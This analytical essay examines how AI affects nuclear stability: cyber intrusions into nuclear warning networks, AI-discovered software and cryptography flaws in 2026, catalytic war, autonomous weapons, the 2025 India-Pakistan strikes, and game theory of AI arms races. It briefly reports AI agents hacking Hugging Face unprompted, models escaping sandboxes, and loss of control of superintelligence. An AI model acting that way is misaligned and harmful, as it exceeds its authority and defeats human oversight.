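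A stock of secret flaws also shrinks over time. If a state knows of 100 flaws in a rival's systems, and the rival has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding and fixing each one, about 51 will be left after three years. If AI raises that yearly chance to 60 per cent, only about 6 will be left. A state that searches hard for new flaws may only be replacing the ones it has lost, so even a leaked count of its discoveries would be weak evidence of the pace of an arms race. The state may also be tempted to use its access in a crisis, before it loses it.

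Governments that find a security flaw must decide whether to exploit it or get it fixed. The United States has a formal procedure for this, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the process doesn't weigh secrecy and safety fairly.

Cyber spying is also hard to tell apart from preparation for an attack. Unlike a satellite that photographs a silo, an intruder who can read a network may also be able to shut it down. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe a state that seeks a single capability to "monitor, degrade or disrupt" a rival's nuclear computer systems. The rival can't tell from the access alone which of the three the intruder intends.

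### How an intrusion could look like the start of a war

If two nuclear powers were fighting a conventional war, one might break into a satellite network that the other uses to direct conventional missiles, meaning to disrupt it for a few hours. If the same satellites also watched for a nuclear attack, defenders who found the intruder would see an enemy inside their warning system. A first strike might well begin with the same kind of intrusion, because the attacker would want to delay the warning and stop the order to retaliate.

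Avin and Amadae call networks like this "entangled". The attacker may not know that the network has a nuclear role, and may regard the operation as conventional while the victim sees it as an attack on its nuclear forces. Entangled systems also tend to get less protection, because their owners often don't class them as nuclear.

The defenders might need days to work out what the intruder's software can do. In the meantime they could disperse their launchers or raise their alert level, which might alarm the other side.

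The discovery is more alarming if the defenders think their rivals rarely spy on that network unless they are planning a first strike. Suppose leaders put the chance of an imminent first strike at 2 per cent, and believe that a rival planning one would enter the network 90 per cent of the time. If they think a rival with no such plan would be there 60 per cent of the time, finding an intruder raises their estimate only to about 3 per cent. If they think a rival with no such plan would be there 5 per cent of the time, their estimate rises to about 27 per cent.

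When conventional and nuclear forces share a network, an enemy has conventional reasons to enter it, which ought to make a harmless explanation for an intrusion more believable. But those reasons also give the enemy grounds to attack the network during a conventional war, when the victim is least likely to believe that explanation. If the attack works, the victim loses part of its nuclear warning, whatever the intruder intended.

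Better defences could also cause a scare. If a new AI tool found an intruder who had been in the network for two years, officials in a crisis might mistake an old spying operation for a new attack.

An AI agent might also break into a network without anyone ordering it to. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hugging Face has no nuclear role, but a government that found a rival country's AI agent in a military network might not believe it got there by accident.

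American policy leaves open a nuclear response to some cyberattacks. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, explains that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to an attack on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems, without limiting the kind of weapon used in the attack. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, said that a cyberattack could qualify if its physical effects were comparable to those of a significant conventional attack. Spying would not meet that standard, but it is less clear whether an operation that blinded a warning satellite without damaging it would.

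These arguments are about what could happen. Avin and Amadae concede that it isn't easy to trace a path from a break-in at a peripheral system to an unauthorised launch.

### What AI can find in late 2026

In 2023 Tamburrini cited a finding that there were no publicly known cases of machine learning being used to attack a system directly. AI has since become far better at attacking systems. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

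OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before the release, the company wrote that it would at first limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. Such limits apply only to its own customers, and a rival government may develop or steal a model with similar skills.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give companies and open-source projects early use of its Mythos model for finding flaws in important software. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that a newer version, Mythos 5.2, is better at finding them.

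In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also warned about attacks using such models. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months." In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote of a "limited window" to improve defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell defensive tools, but they were also warning about their own products.

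None of this measures how well AI would do against nuclear command. Most of the published evidence concerns commercial and open-source software, which researchers can examine freely. Avin and Amadae note that states have protected the core of their nuclear command systems much better than the satellites, logistics and planning tools around it. Operators can also keep a system off networks, so an attacker needs physical access. But Tamburrini warns that modernisation adds new functions, which create new places to attack, and that some military contractors use ordinary commercial hardware and software.

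### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets the recipient check who sent them. A nuclear command system needs both, because an enemy who could read its messages might learn its plans, and one who could forge them might send a false order or warning.

Much of today's cryptography relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems that should be too hard for both. AI produced three sets of results on cryptography in the second half of 2026, which are easy to confuse.

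| Date | What AI found | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| July | Better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a very common cipher | None at present |
| Late November | A theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography | None in practice |
| December | Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | No immediate threat to the public; details secret |

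The July and November results came from Anthropic. Matishak and Martin (2026) report that the company gave its November findings to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. Anthropic and OpenAI made the December findings separately, according to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic 2026). The weaknesses they found have always existed but don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

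Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects American ones, had urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. In a joint statement with two other agencies that day, it wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

Neither the companies' statement nor the NSA's call is evidence that anyone has broken into a nuclear system. The NSA advises replacing old cryptography before an enemy can break it. This advice applies to the government's most sensitive military systems, so it probably covers some of the networks that carry nuclear orders. According to Matishak and Martin, the accompanying guidance lists encryption methods to remove but doesn't describe any of them as broken, and none is approved for national security systems.

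Better-informed people differ in how alarmed they sound. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He called the discovery "a big deal" and told people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods. But the NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, which would be odd if the agency thought an enemy could already break them. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to switch quickly.

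For now, the more plausible nuclear risk is that a rival will decrypt old secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Ten-year-old messages about submarine patrols or command procedures could still help a rival. Forging a launch order would be much harder, because the attacker would have to defeat the protection in use at the time, get onto the right network and imitate the rest of the procedure.

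### Attack against defence

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so a defender has to deal with all of them, and the last few repairs matter most. If a system has 1,000 flaws and its owner repairs 99 per cent, 10 are left. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of finding each one would find at least one 97 per cent of the time. If the owner repairs 99.9 per cent, one is left and the attacker's chance falls to 30 per cent.

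This calculation is too pessimistic if both sides use similar AI, because they will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who searches first can then fix many flaws the attacker would have found. The defender also has the source code and can test the system openly, while an outsider may have neither advantage.

Finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The developers of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

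VulnCheck sells security services, and its figures leave out a lot. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objects that the public record covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The repair rate across the whole project is therefore unknown, and probably higher. A published repair can also help attackers until everyone has installed it, because it reveals the flaw.

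AI can also help engineers prove mathematically that code is free of certain kinds of flaw. Such a proof covers every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. But the proof applies only to the property and code the engineers chose, and a proven program still fails if an insider misuses it or a sensor sends it false data. Avin and Amadae point out that nobody can give such a guarantee for a whole nuclear command system, which includes contractors, officers and thousands of components. The security of the whole system depends on making attacks too expensive or too risky, and AI could undermine it by making them cheaper.

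Defenders may gain most in cryptography. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI had become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, because the world was already moving to new standards and could test them thoroughly first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography relies on. The December findings fit his hopeful scenario so far, because the replacements already exist and the weaknesses don't affect them.

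For nuclear forces, the balance depends more on how quickly each state can repair old equipment than on who has the best AI model. Operators can't simply switch off a warning system to install an update, and a state with little money or few engineers may leave known flaws in place for years.

### What governments say about their rivals

The American statements contain some evidence of rivalry. In their joint statement, the NSA and its partners stressed continued US leadership and the need to prepare for the use of AI by "cybercriminals and our adversaries", but named no country. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

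The available Chinese and Russian statements are older and more general. A 2017 Chinese government plan called for AI to become "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation". President Putin said that year that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Both statements suggest ambition, but neither concerns cyber operations against nuclear command. China's 2025 white paper comes closer because it complained about military uses of cyberspace and AI together, but it did not link them to any particular Chinese programme.

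There is less evidence that states are responding to their rivals' advances. The United States sped up its switch to new encryption because American companies had found weaknesses, not because officials had announced a Chinese or Russian breakthrough. President Trump had already ordered agencies in June to move their most important systems to new encryption by 2030 and new digital signatures by 2031. Washington was preparing for what rivals might do, and such a purely defensive step does not make any other country's weapons less safe.

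More AI research on cryptography may soon be secret. The NSA is considering security clearances for people who use AI in sensitive cryptography research, and limits on what commercial users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Rivals might see such rules as a sensible precaution or as a sign that the United States is keeping a weapon for itself.

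The 2018 US nuclear policy shows that an attack on command systems could affect a decision to use nuclear weapons. But the policy predates today's AI models and covers attacks by any means, so it isn't an example of AI changing the rules for launching nuclear weapons.

### A war that a third party provokes

The discussion so far has assumed that the intruder is one of the two nuclear rivals. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, considers a third party, a state or a group such as terrorists, that tricks two nuclear powers into fighting each other. Such a war is called catalytic because a chemical catalyst sets off a reaction and comes out unchanged. During the Cold War, people feared that a small nuclear power might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union this way, but it never happened.

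Johnson begins with a real deception from 2016, when a news site falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction. Johnson mentions no use of AI and no change in nuclear forces, so the episode shows that a false report can fool a minister, but not that it can start a war.

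In his more dangerous version, the third party uses AI-assisted cyber operations against early-warning satellites or radars. Johnson thinks this is probably beyond less capable groups today, but expects AI to lower the barrier. False news and faked recordings are much easier to produce, and they could make a false warning seem more believable. For the plan to end in nuclear war, all of the following would have to be true:

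- The deception reaches people who can influence a nuclear decision.
- It survives their checks, including sensors that work on different principles and any direct contact with the accused government.
- The two states are already hostile enough for the attack to seem likely.
- The victim blames the other nuclear power and not the third party.
- Its leaders fire before the truth comes out.

If each condition had a 30 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the plan would succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time. If a severe crisis doubled each figure to 60 per cent, the chance would be nearly 8 per cent, or 32 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show why a trick that is almost harmless in normal times could be dangerous in a crisis. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan, which fought a short conflict in 2025, would have less time for checks than states on different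 continents.

The third party would also need a motive and would have to expect to escape the consequences. A neighbouring state within reach of the fallout probably could not expect that, nor could a government that the victims might later identify. A group with less to lose might accept those risks but is less likely to have the skill to deceive a warning system. AI would make Johnson's scenario more likely chiefly by giving that skill to people who already have the motive.

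## Autonomous weapons that can threaten nuclear forces

Drones and warships are much easier to observe than cyber weapons because they appear in parades, state television reports and satellite photographs. This makes rivalry in autonomous weapons the most visible part of the competition in military AI. But it is hard to tell from a photograph what a vehicle can do without a human operator.

### Remote control and autonomy

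US military rules define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human help, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Most drones don't meet this definition. A pilot steers them by camera, or they fly to coordinates entered before launch. Others have limited AI functions, such as software that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has chosen.

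Flying drones by remote control takes a lot of people. According to CSIS, a typical strike mission in Ukraine needs three to six people for each drone that hits a target. At that rate, 1,000 drones in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. Jamming, hills or distance can also cut the link between a drone and its pilot.

Nuclear forces are hard to attack by remote control. Mobile launchers are usually far from the border, and radio barely reaches a drone hunting submarines deep underwater. Autonomy could therefore make a bigger difference against these targets than against a trench a few kilometres away.

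### What the three powers have

The US Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 is still a plan. A command of this kind needs legislation, and a team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule that the team's leaders set on 30 November. They planned to send the armed forces guidance and instructions to create careers in robotics by 4 December, discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January. The command is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress passes no law, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

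Each service will also set up its own part of the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Demarest (2026) reports in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* that the Army has already created an autonomy command.

Much of the new command's equipment may be remotely controlled, despite the command's name. Under the memo, its job is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and to work on "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. A remotely piloted drone can do that. The memo's mission statement does not mention nuclear forces.

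China's GJ-11 stealth attack drone is in service. Chinese state media showed it in service in November 2025 and have since reported its first live-fire strike, though Saalman still listed it as a test model in February 2026. According to state television, as reported in Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), operators control the whole flight from a cabin that a transport aircraft can carry to the front. The GJ-11 may well have some AI on board, but the Chinese account describes a remotely piloted aircraft.

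China also says that a naval version, the GJ-21, has taken off from an assault ship and landed back on it (Trevithick, 2026, *Stealthy GJ-21 Drone Has Launched And Recovered From Type 076*). A successful trial is stronger evidence of capability than an appearance in a parade, but it does not show that China has a working squadron.

China's uncrewed submarines are more unusual. Covert Shores' *Second Chinese Uncrewed Submarine Mothership* (2026) describes at least two types in testing, about 35 and 45 metres long and probably armed. The American Orca is about an eighth of their size. In October 2026 a shipyard in Guangzhou launched a second large ship that appears designed to carry them. In Covert Shores' *China’s Innovative new Uncrewed Submarine Mothership* (2026), the naval analyst H. I. Sutton had predicted that special docks would be an early sign of a move from testing to regular use.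 But China has not declared the effort, according to Sutton's *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (2026). Outsiders also can't tell from photographs how well the submarines navigate or recognise a target.

Russia has by far the most experience of using drones in war. President Putin has said Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and Russian industry made more than 1.5 million in 2024. Many were small drones that a pilot steers by camera. According to CSIS, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, though it may have built more or fewer drones that month. The basic Shahed flies to fixed coordinates and doesn't choose a target.

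Russia's V2U drone comes closer to real autonomy. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, though Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper it writes that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement is safer, because a drone that picks its own target may still depend on people to choose the area and plan the mission.

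| System | Stage | Control |
|---|---|---|
| US Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned for October 2027 | Likely to use both remote control and autonomy |
| China's GJ-11 | In service | Operators on the ground |
| China's large uncrewed submarines | Prototypes in testing | Unknown |
| Russia's Shahed-type drones | In mass use | Mostly preset coordinates |
| Russia's V2U | In use in Ukraine | Reportedly selects its own targets |
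| Russia's Poseidon | In testing | Reportedly autonomous after launch |

### Which weapons could reach nuclear forces

Small drones can wreck parked bombers, radars and the trucks that carry missiles, though they can't destroy missile silos. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine destroyed bombers this way, using 117 drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia on lorries and launched close to several air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Pilots steered the drones over Russian mobile networks, and the security service said AI software could take over if the signal failed.

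Mobile launchers are harder targets, but a drone, unlike a ballistic missile, can wait overhead. A drone that flies at 180 km/h can reach a launcher 20 kilometres away in less than seven minutes, and its camera can follow the launcher in the meantime. A ballistic missile usually takes much longer to arrive, which gives the launcher time to drive away.

If each drone could search a strip 2 kilometres wide at 180 km/h, it would cover 360 square kilometres an hour, and about 280 drones could search 100,000 square kilometres every hour. But they would first have to get there. From 1,000 kilometres away, that would take more than five hours, and the defender would probably see them coming. Swarms look more useful for exhausting air defences so that faster weapons can follow. If a base has 40 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping a drone, an attack by 100 drones would leave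 about 68 still flying.

Whether a drone can threaten nuclear forces also depends on geography. The GJ-11 can't reach American silos from China, but Indian bases are much closer. American drones would have to cross a lot of defended territory to threaten launchers deep inside Russia or China.

Undersea drones might one day trail missile submarines, although these are very difficult to track. A drone that found one would also have to report its position. If the drone came near the surface to transmit every six hours, a submarine moving at 5 knots could travel 55 kilometres between reports. An armed drone could avoid this delay by attacking on its own, but it might mistake a nuclear missile submarine for an ordinary one and sink it.

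China may want its undersea drones mainly for purposes other than threatening nuclear forces. In *Mike Horowitz Testimony* (2026), Horowitz told a US congressional commission that China wanted to challenge American undersea power but did not yet have the capacity. He focused on attack submarines and a war over Taiwan, and called these conclusions tentative because so little information is public. China is testing its prototypes at Hainan, where it bases missile submarines, so it might also use the drones to protect its own nuclear deterrent.

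Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead create a different danger, because an enemy attacking the conventional ones may destroy nuclear ones by mistake. The conventional version of China's DF-26, for example, can attack ships. Suppose 20 DF-26 launchers are in the field and five carry nuclear warheads. If an enemy destroys five launchers at random to protect its fleet, the chance that at least one was nuclear is about 81 per cent. AI that found the launchers faster would lead to more strikes of this kind unless it could also identify which warhead each one carried.

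Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, is the clearest case of autonomy in a nuclear weapon. Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had run the torpedo's reactor in a test for the first time. SIPRI notes that Poseidon will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. People would still choose the target, as they do for a ballistic missile, but the journey would be much longer. At 100 km/h, Poseidon would take more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometres. It would have to navigate and avoid obstacles on its own throughout, and a war might end before it arrived.

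That makes Poseidon a poor weapon for a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles, and better suited to retaliation against coastal cities. Putin presented it in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. Autonomy may have helped make the weapon possible, but it was not the stated reason for building it.

### From a conventional strike to nuclear use

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, explains how AI outside nuclear systems could lead to nuclear war. The paper distinguishes escalation that a state intends, escalation that it causes without expecting to, and escalation that begins with a mistaken or unauthorised act.

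An attack on nuclear-related targets could lead to nuclear use even if the attacker never meant to threaten the other side's deterrent. Suppose a state at war sends drones against an air base because the fighters there are bombing its troops. The base also has nuclear-capable aircraft, and a nearby radar gives warning of missile attacks. The defender loses some of both kinds of aircraft and can't tell whether the attacker will stop, so it has good reason to think its deterrent is the target. If its leaders expect to lose the rest of their nuclear weapons, they may decide to use them while they can.

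Autonomous weapons could make this worse even if they don't work well. An attacker who trusts them may be more willing to try a strike on nuclear forces, and a defender who believes they work may panic sooner.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect less danger from states that store warheads apart from their missiles, because those states need longer to launch. Like Lieber and Press, they think large and varied arsenals will remain fairly secure in the near term, while small ones may become more vulnerable. Neighbouring states have less warning of an attack, but fear of fallout on their own soil may partly offset that danger.

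The Ukrainian attacks fit this account. Ukraine has hit Russian bomber bases and early-warning radars with drones that SIPRI describes as AI-enabled, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. Russia still had its missile silos and submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The same damage might have alarmed Russia much more if the United States had caused it.

### India's strikes on Pakistani air bases

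The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a more direct test, because both sides had nuclear weapons. It began after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said belonged to militant groups. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border, and India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases. The Indian government later listed 11 bases among its targets.

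Some of the bases probably had nuclear roles. Nur Khan, outside Islamabad, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Outside analysts have long believed that Mirage aircraft at Rafiqui could deliver nuclear bombs, and that F-16s at Mushaf, near Sargodha, might too. There is no public evidence that India destroyed a nuclear weapon or was trying to. They also supported the conventional air war, which was reason enough to attack them.

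Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He had an interest in making India look reckless, but the missile, a BrahMos, flies at almost three times the speed of sound and had a short distance to cover, so the military can't have had much time.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. An Indian general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, said in October 2025 that the army had used AI widely to combine sensor data, assess threats and build a shared picture of the battlefield. Press reports often called the conflict the first drone war between nuclear powers. Both descriptions can be accurate even if AI made little difference to the strikes on the air bases, which don't move and have coordinates that are easy to find. India hit them with missiles that were aimed by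 people and guided by methods that predate current AI.

The strongest case that autonomy played a part concerns the Harop, an Israeli-made drone that India used against air-defence radars. It can circle over an area and dive on a radar after detecting its signal. An operator can approve or call off the attack, but the drone can also home in on the signal by itself. India has not published how it used its Harops. If they weakened Pakistan's defences, autonomy may have helped the later missiles get through. Those missile attacks would still have been conventional strikes that Indian leaders chose to make.

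Both governments tried to limit the fighting. India called its first strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and stressed that it had avoided military bases, but that restraint lasted three days. An Indian air marshal publicly denied rumours that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. Pakistani officials said on 10 May that the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons would meet, but the defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place or was planned. Other countries, especially the United States, pressed both sides to stop. On the afternoon of 10 May, the two armies' directors of operations agreed to a ceasefire by telephone.

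Indian and Pakistani military leaders later played down the nuclear danger. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, Pakistan's most senior officer, told Reuters that neither country had moved towards using nuclear weapons. His Indian counterpart, General Anil Chauhan, said there was a lot of room below the nuclear threshold. They may be right, but each had reason to appear in control. India's success could also encourage bolder strikes next time. Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would no longer give in to "nuclear blackmail".

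Pakistan's clearest public response was to announce an Army Rocket Force in August 2025 to operate conventional missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its nuclear stockpile did not grow during 2025, but warheads take time to produce, so a nuclear response could still come.

### Does the drone competition affect nuclear forces?

The evidence of rivalry is strong on the American side. In a Department of War memo of 29 June, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth wrote that adversaries together make millions of unmanned systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them. He put most smaller drones, uncrewed vessels and their software under one manager. He named no country, and in September he explained the new command by citing lessons from Ukraine. China discloses less, but Saalman cites Chinese university research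 on how to fight and jam American swarms.

The pace varies by weapon. Russia's reported tenfold increase in a year is extraordinary even for a country at war. The GJ-11 was first paraded in 2019 and took six more years to appear publicly in service, which is not unusually fast for a military aircraft.

The best evidence of response also comes from the war in Ukraine. Russian military writers saw Ukraine's Delta software, which combines reports from drones and other sensors, as a clear advantage, and CSIS reports that Russia has urgently begun building an equivalent called Svod. An arms race requires this kind of reaction, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Hegseth's memo is written evidence that rivals' production influenced an American decision. There is less sign of a reaction at sea, where Covert Shores finds no programme elsewhere that is trying to catch up with China's largest uncrewed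 submarines.

There is good evidence of a race in conventional drones, at least between Russia and Ukraine, and the United States is trying to join it. Most of these drones are for killing soldiers, destroying vehicles or sinking ships, so the race could continue for years without any change to nuclear warheads or launch rules.

The nuclear doctrine that Russia adopted in November 2024 comes closest to linking autonomous weapons to nuclear use. The 2020 version listed reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. The new version extends this to a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and other aerial weapons that cross Russia's border. SIPRI sees the explicit mention of drones as a sign of Russian concern about Ukrainian attacks.

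Russia did change its nuclear rule, and the change covers drones, but the rule doesn't distinguish autonomous drones from piloted ones. Moscow had other reasons for the revision. Putin announced it while Western governments were debating whether to let Ukraine fire their missiles deep into Russia. Chernavskikh and Palayer also think China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to fear of advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. If so, the build-up is partly a response to the accuracy and reach those weapons already have, and autonomy would become a reason only in the future.

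## Building first in case the rival does

Governments often arm against weapons that a rival does not yet have. Pre-emptive development means building a capability because a rival might build it first. It differs from a pre-emptive strike, in which a state attacks an enemy that seems about to attack. Richardson's model leaves out pre-emptive development, which also complicates the response test because forecasts can prompt two states to arm against each other before either has built anything.

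### The case for not waiting

The argument for building first is strongest when the first state to have a weapon would gain a decisive lead that nobody could reverse. Suppose a weapon takes four years to build, and spies usually discover a rival's programme two years after it starts. A state that waits for proof will finish two years behind. Waiting would be reckless if the rival could use those two years to dictate terms. But if the rival would only have a somewhat better missile, waiting would do little harm, and the state might never need to spend the money.

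Some people think superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would give its owner a lead of the first kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States had to build it before China for this reason. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes such a race but sets out two conditions under which the lead would be decisive. The leading state's military power would have to grow so fast that rivals' own projects could not keep up. AI would also have to undermine nuclear retaliation, because a rival that can still destroy the leading state's cities can deter it.

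The second condition is hard to meet. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that even very advanced AI could make a disarming first strike reliable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the attacker could never test such a complex operation in the real world, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep computers off networks. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that a leader who wrongly believed a rival was close to having this ability might still act on that belief.

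### A game with two states

Whether a state should build first depends on what it expects its rival to do and how much it values each outcome. Suppose two identical states must each decide whether to build a new weapon without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs for one state, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
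| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival builds, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) on average, and building is worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p. Holding back is better when p is below one half. For example, holding back is worth 1.8 and building 1.6 when p is 40 per cent, but these values change to 1.2 and 1.4 when p is 60 per cent. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

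If the payoff for building alone rises from 2 to 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because the state gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and each gets 1, although each would have had 3 if neither had built.

The right policy depends on which game the states are playing. In a stag hunt, a state would hold back if it could verify that its rival was doing the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would want to build even if it knew that its rival had stopped, so an agreement would need penalties as well as verification.

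Much of the dispute about racing is over which of these games the states are playing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon treat the contest as the second in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) disagree in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with a payoff of 4 for racing alone and cut it to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A rival only slightly behind might stay safe, and it could catch up by stealing the leader's model. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

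Cutting the payoff for building alone to 3 is not enough to support much restraint. Racing is then as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so any chance that the rival will race favours racing. If the payoff for building alone, t, is below 3, holding back is better only when p, the chance that the rival races, is below (3 − t)/(4 − t). That limit is one third when t is 2.5 and about 9 per cent when t is 2.9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want enforceable agreements that would reduce the payoff from racing, and their argument needs something of this kind.

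The danger of the technology itself could also change which game the states are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers the risk that a state builds a superintelligence, loses control of it and destroys both sides. Suppose winning is worth 1, catastrophe −9 and a world in which nobody builds 0. If the chance of catastrophe is q, building alone is worth (1 − q) − 9q, or 1 − 10q. Below 10 per cent, a state would want to build even if its rival had stopped, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, the game is a stag hunt. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line would fall to 1 per cent.

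In this model, the dividing line does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state whose rival has stopped cannot lose. But in a stag hunt, the more a state fears losing, the surer it must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

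### What nuclear weapons do to the payoffs

A race between nuclear rivals to build superintelligence could start a catastrophic war before anyone finishes the technology, and the danger grows with the military advantage it is expected to give. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence really would cancel a rival's deterrent, the rival has good reason to attack the project while it still can.

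Suppose building alone is worth 4 if the rival does nothing and −6 if the rival attacks. A 10 per cent chance of attack reduces its average value to 3. A 20 per cent chance reduces it to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the original stag hunt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that either China or the United States would go to war over a project that looked harmless. They think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very fast.

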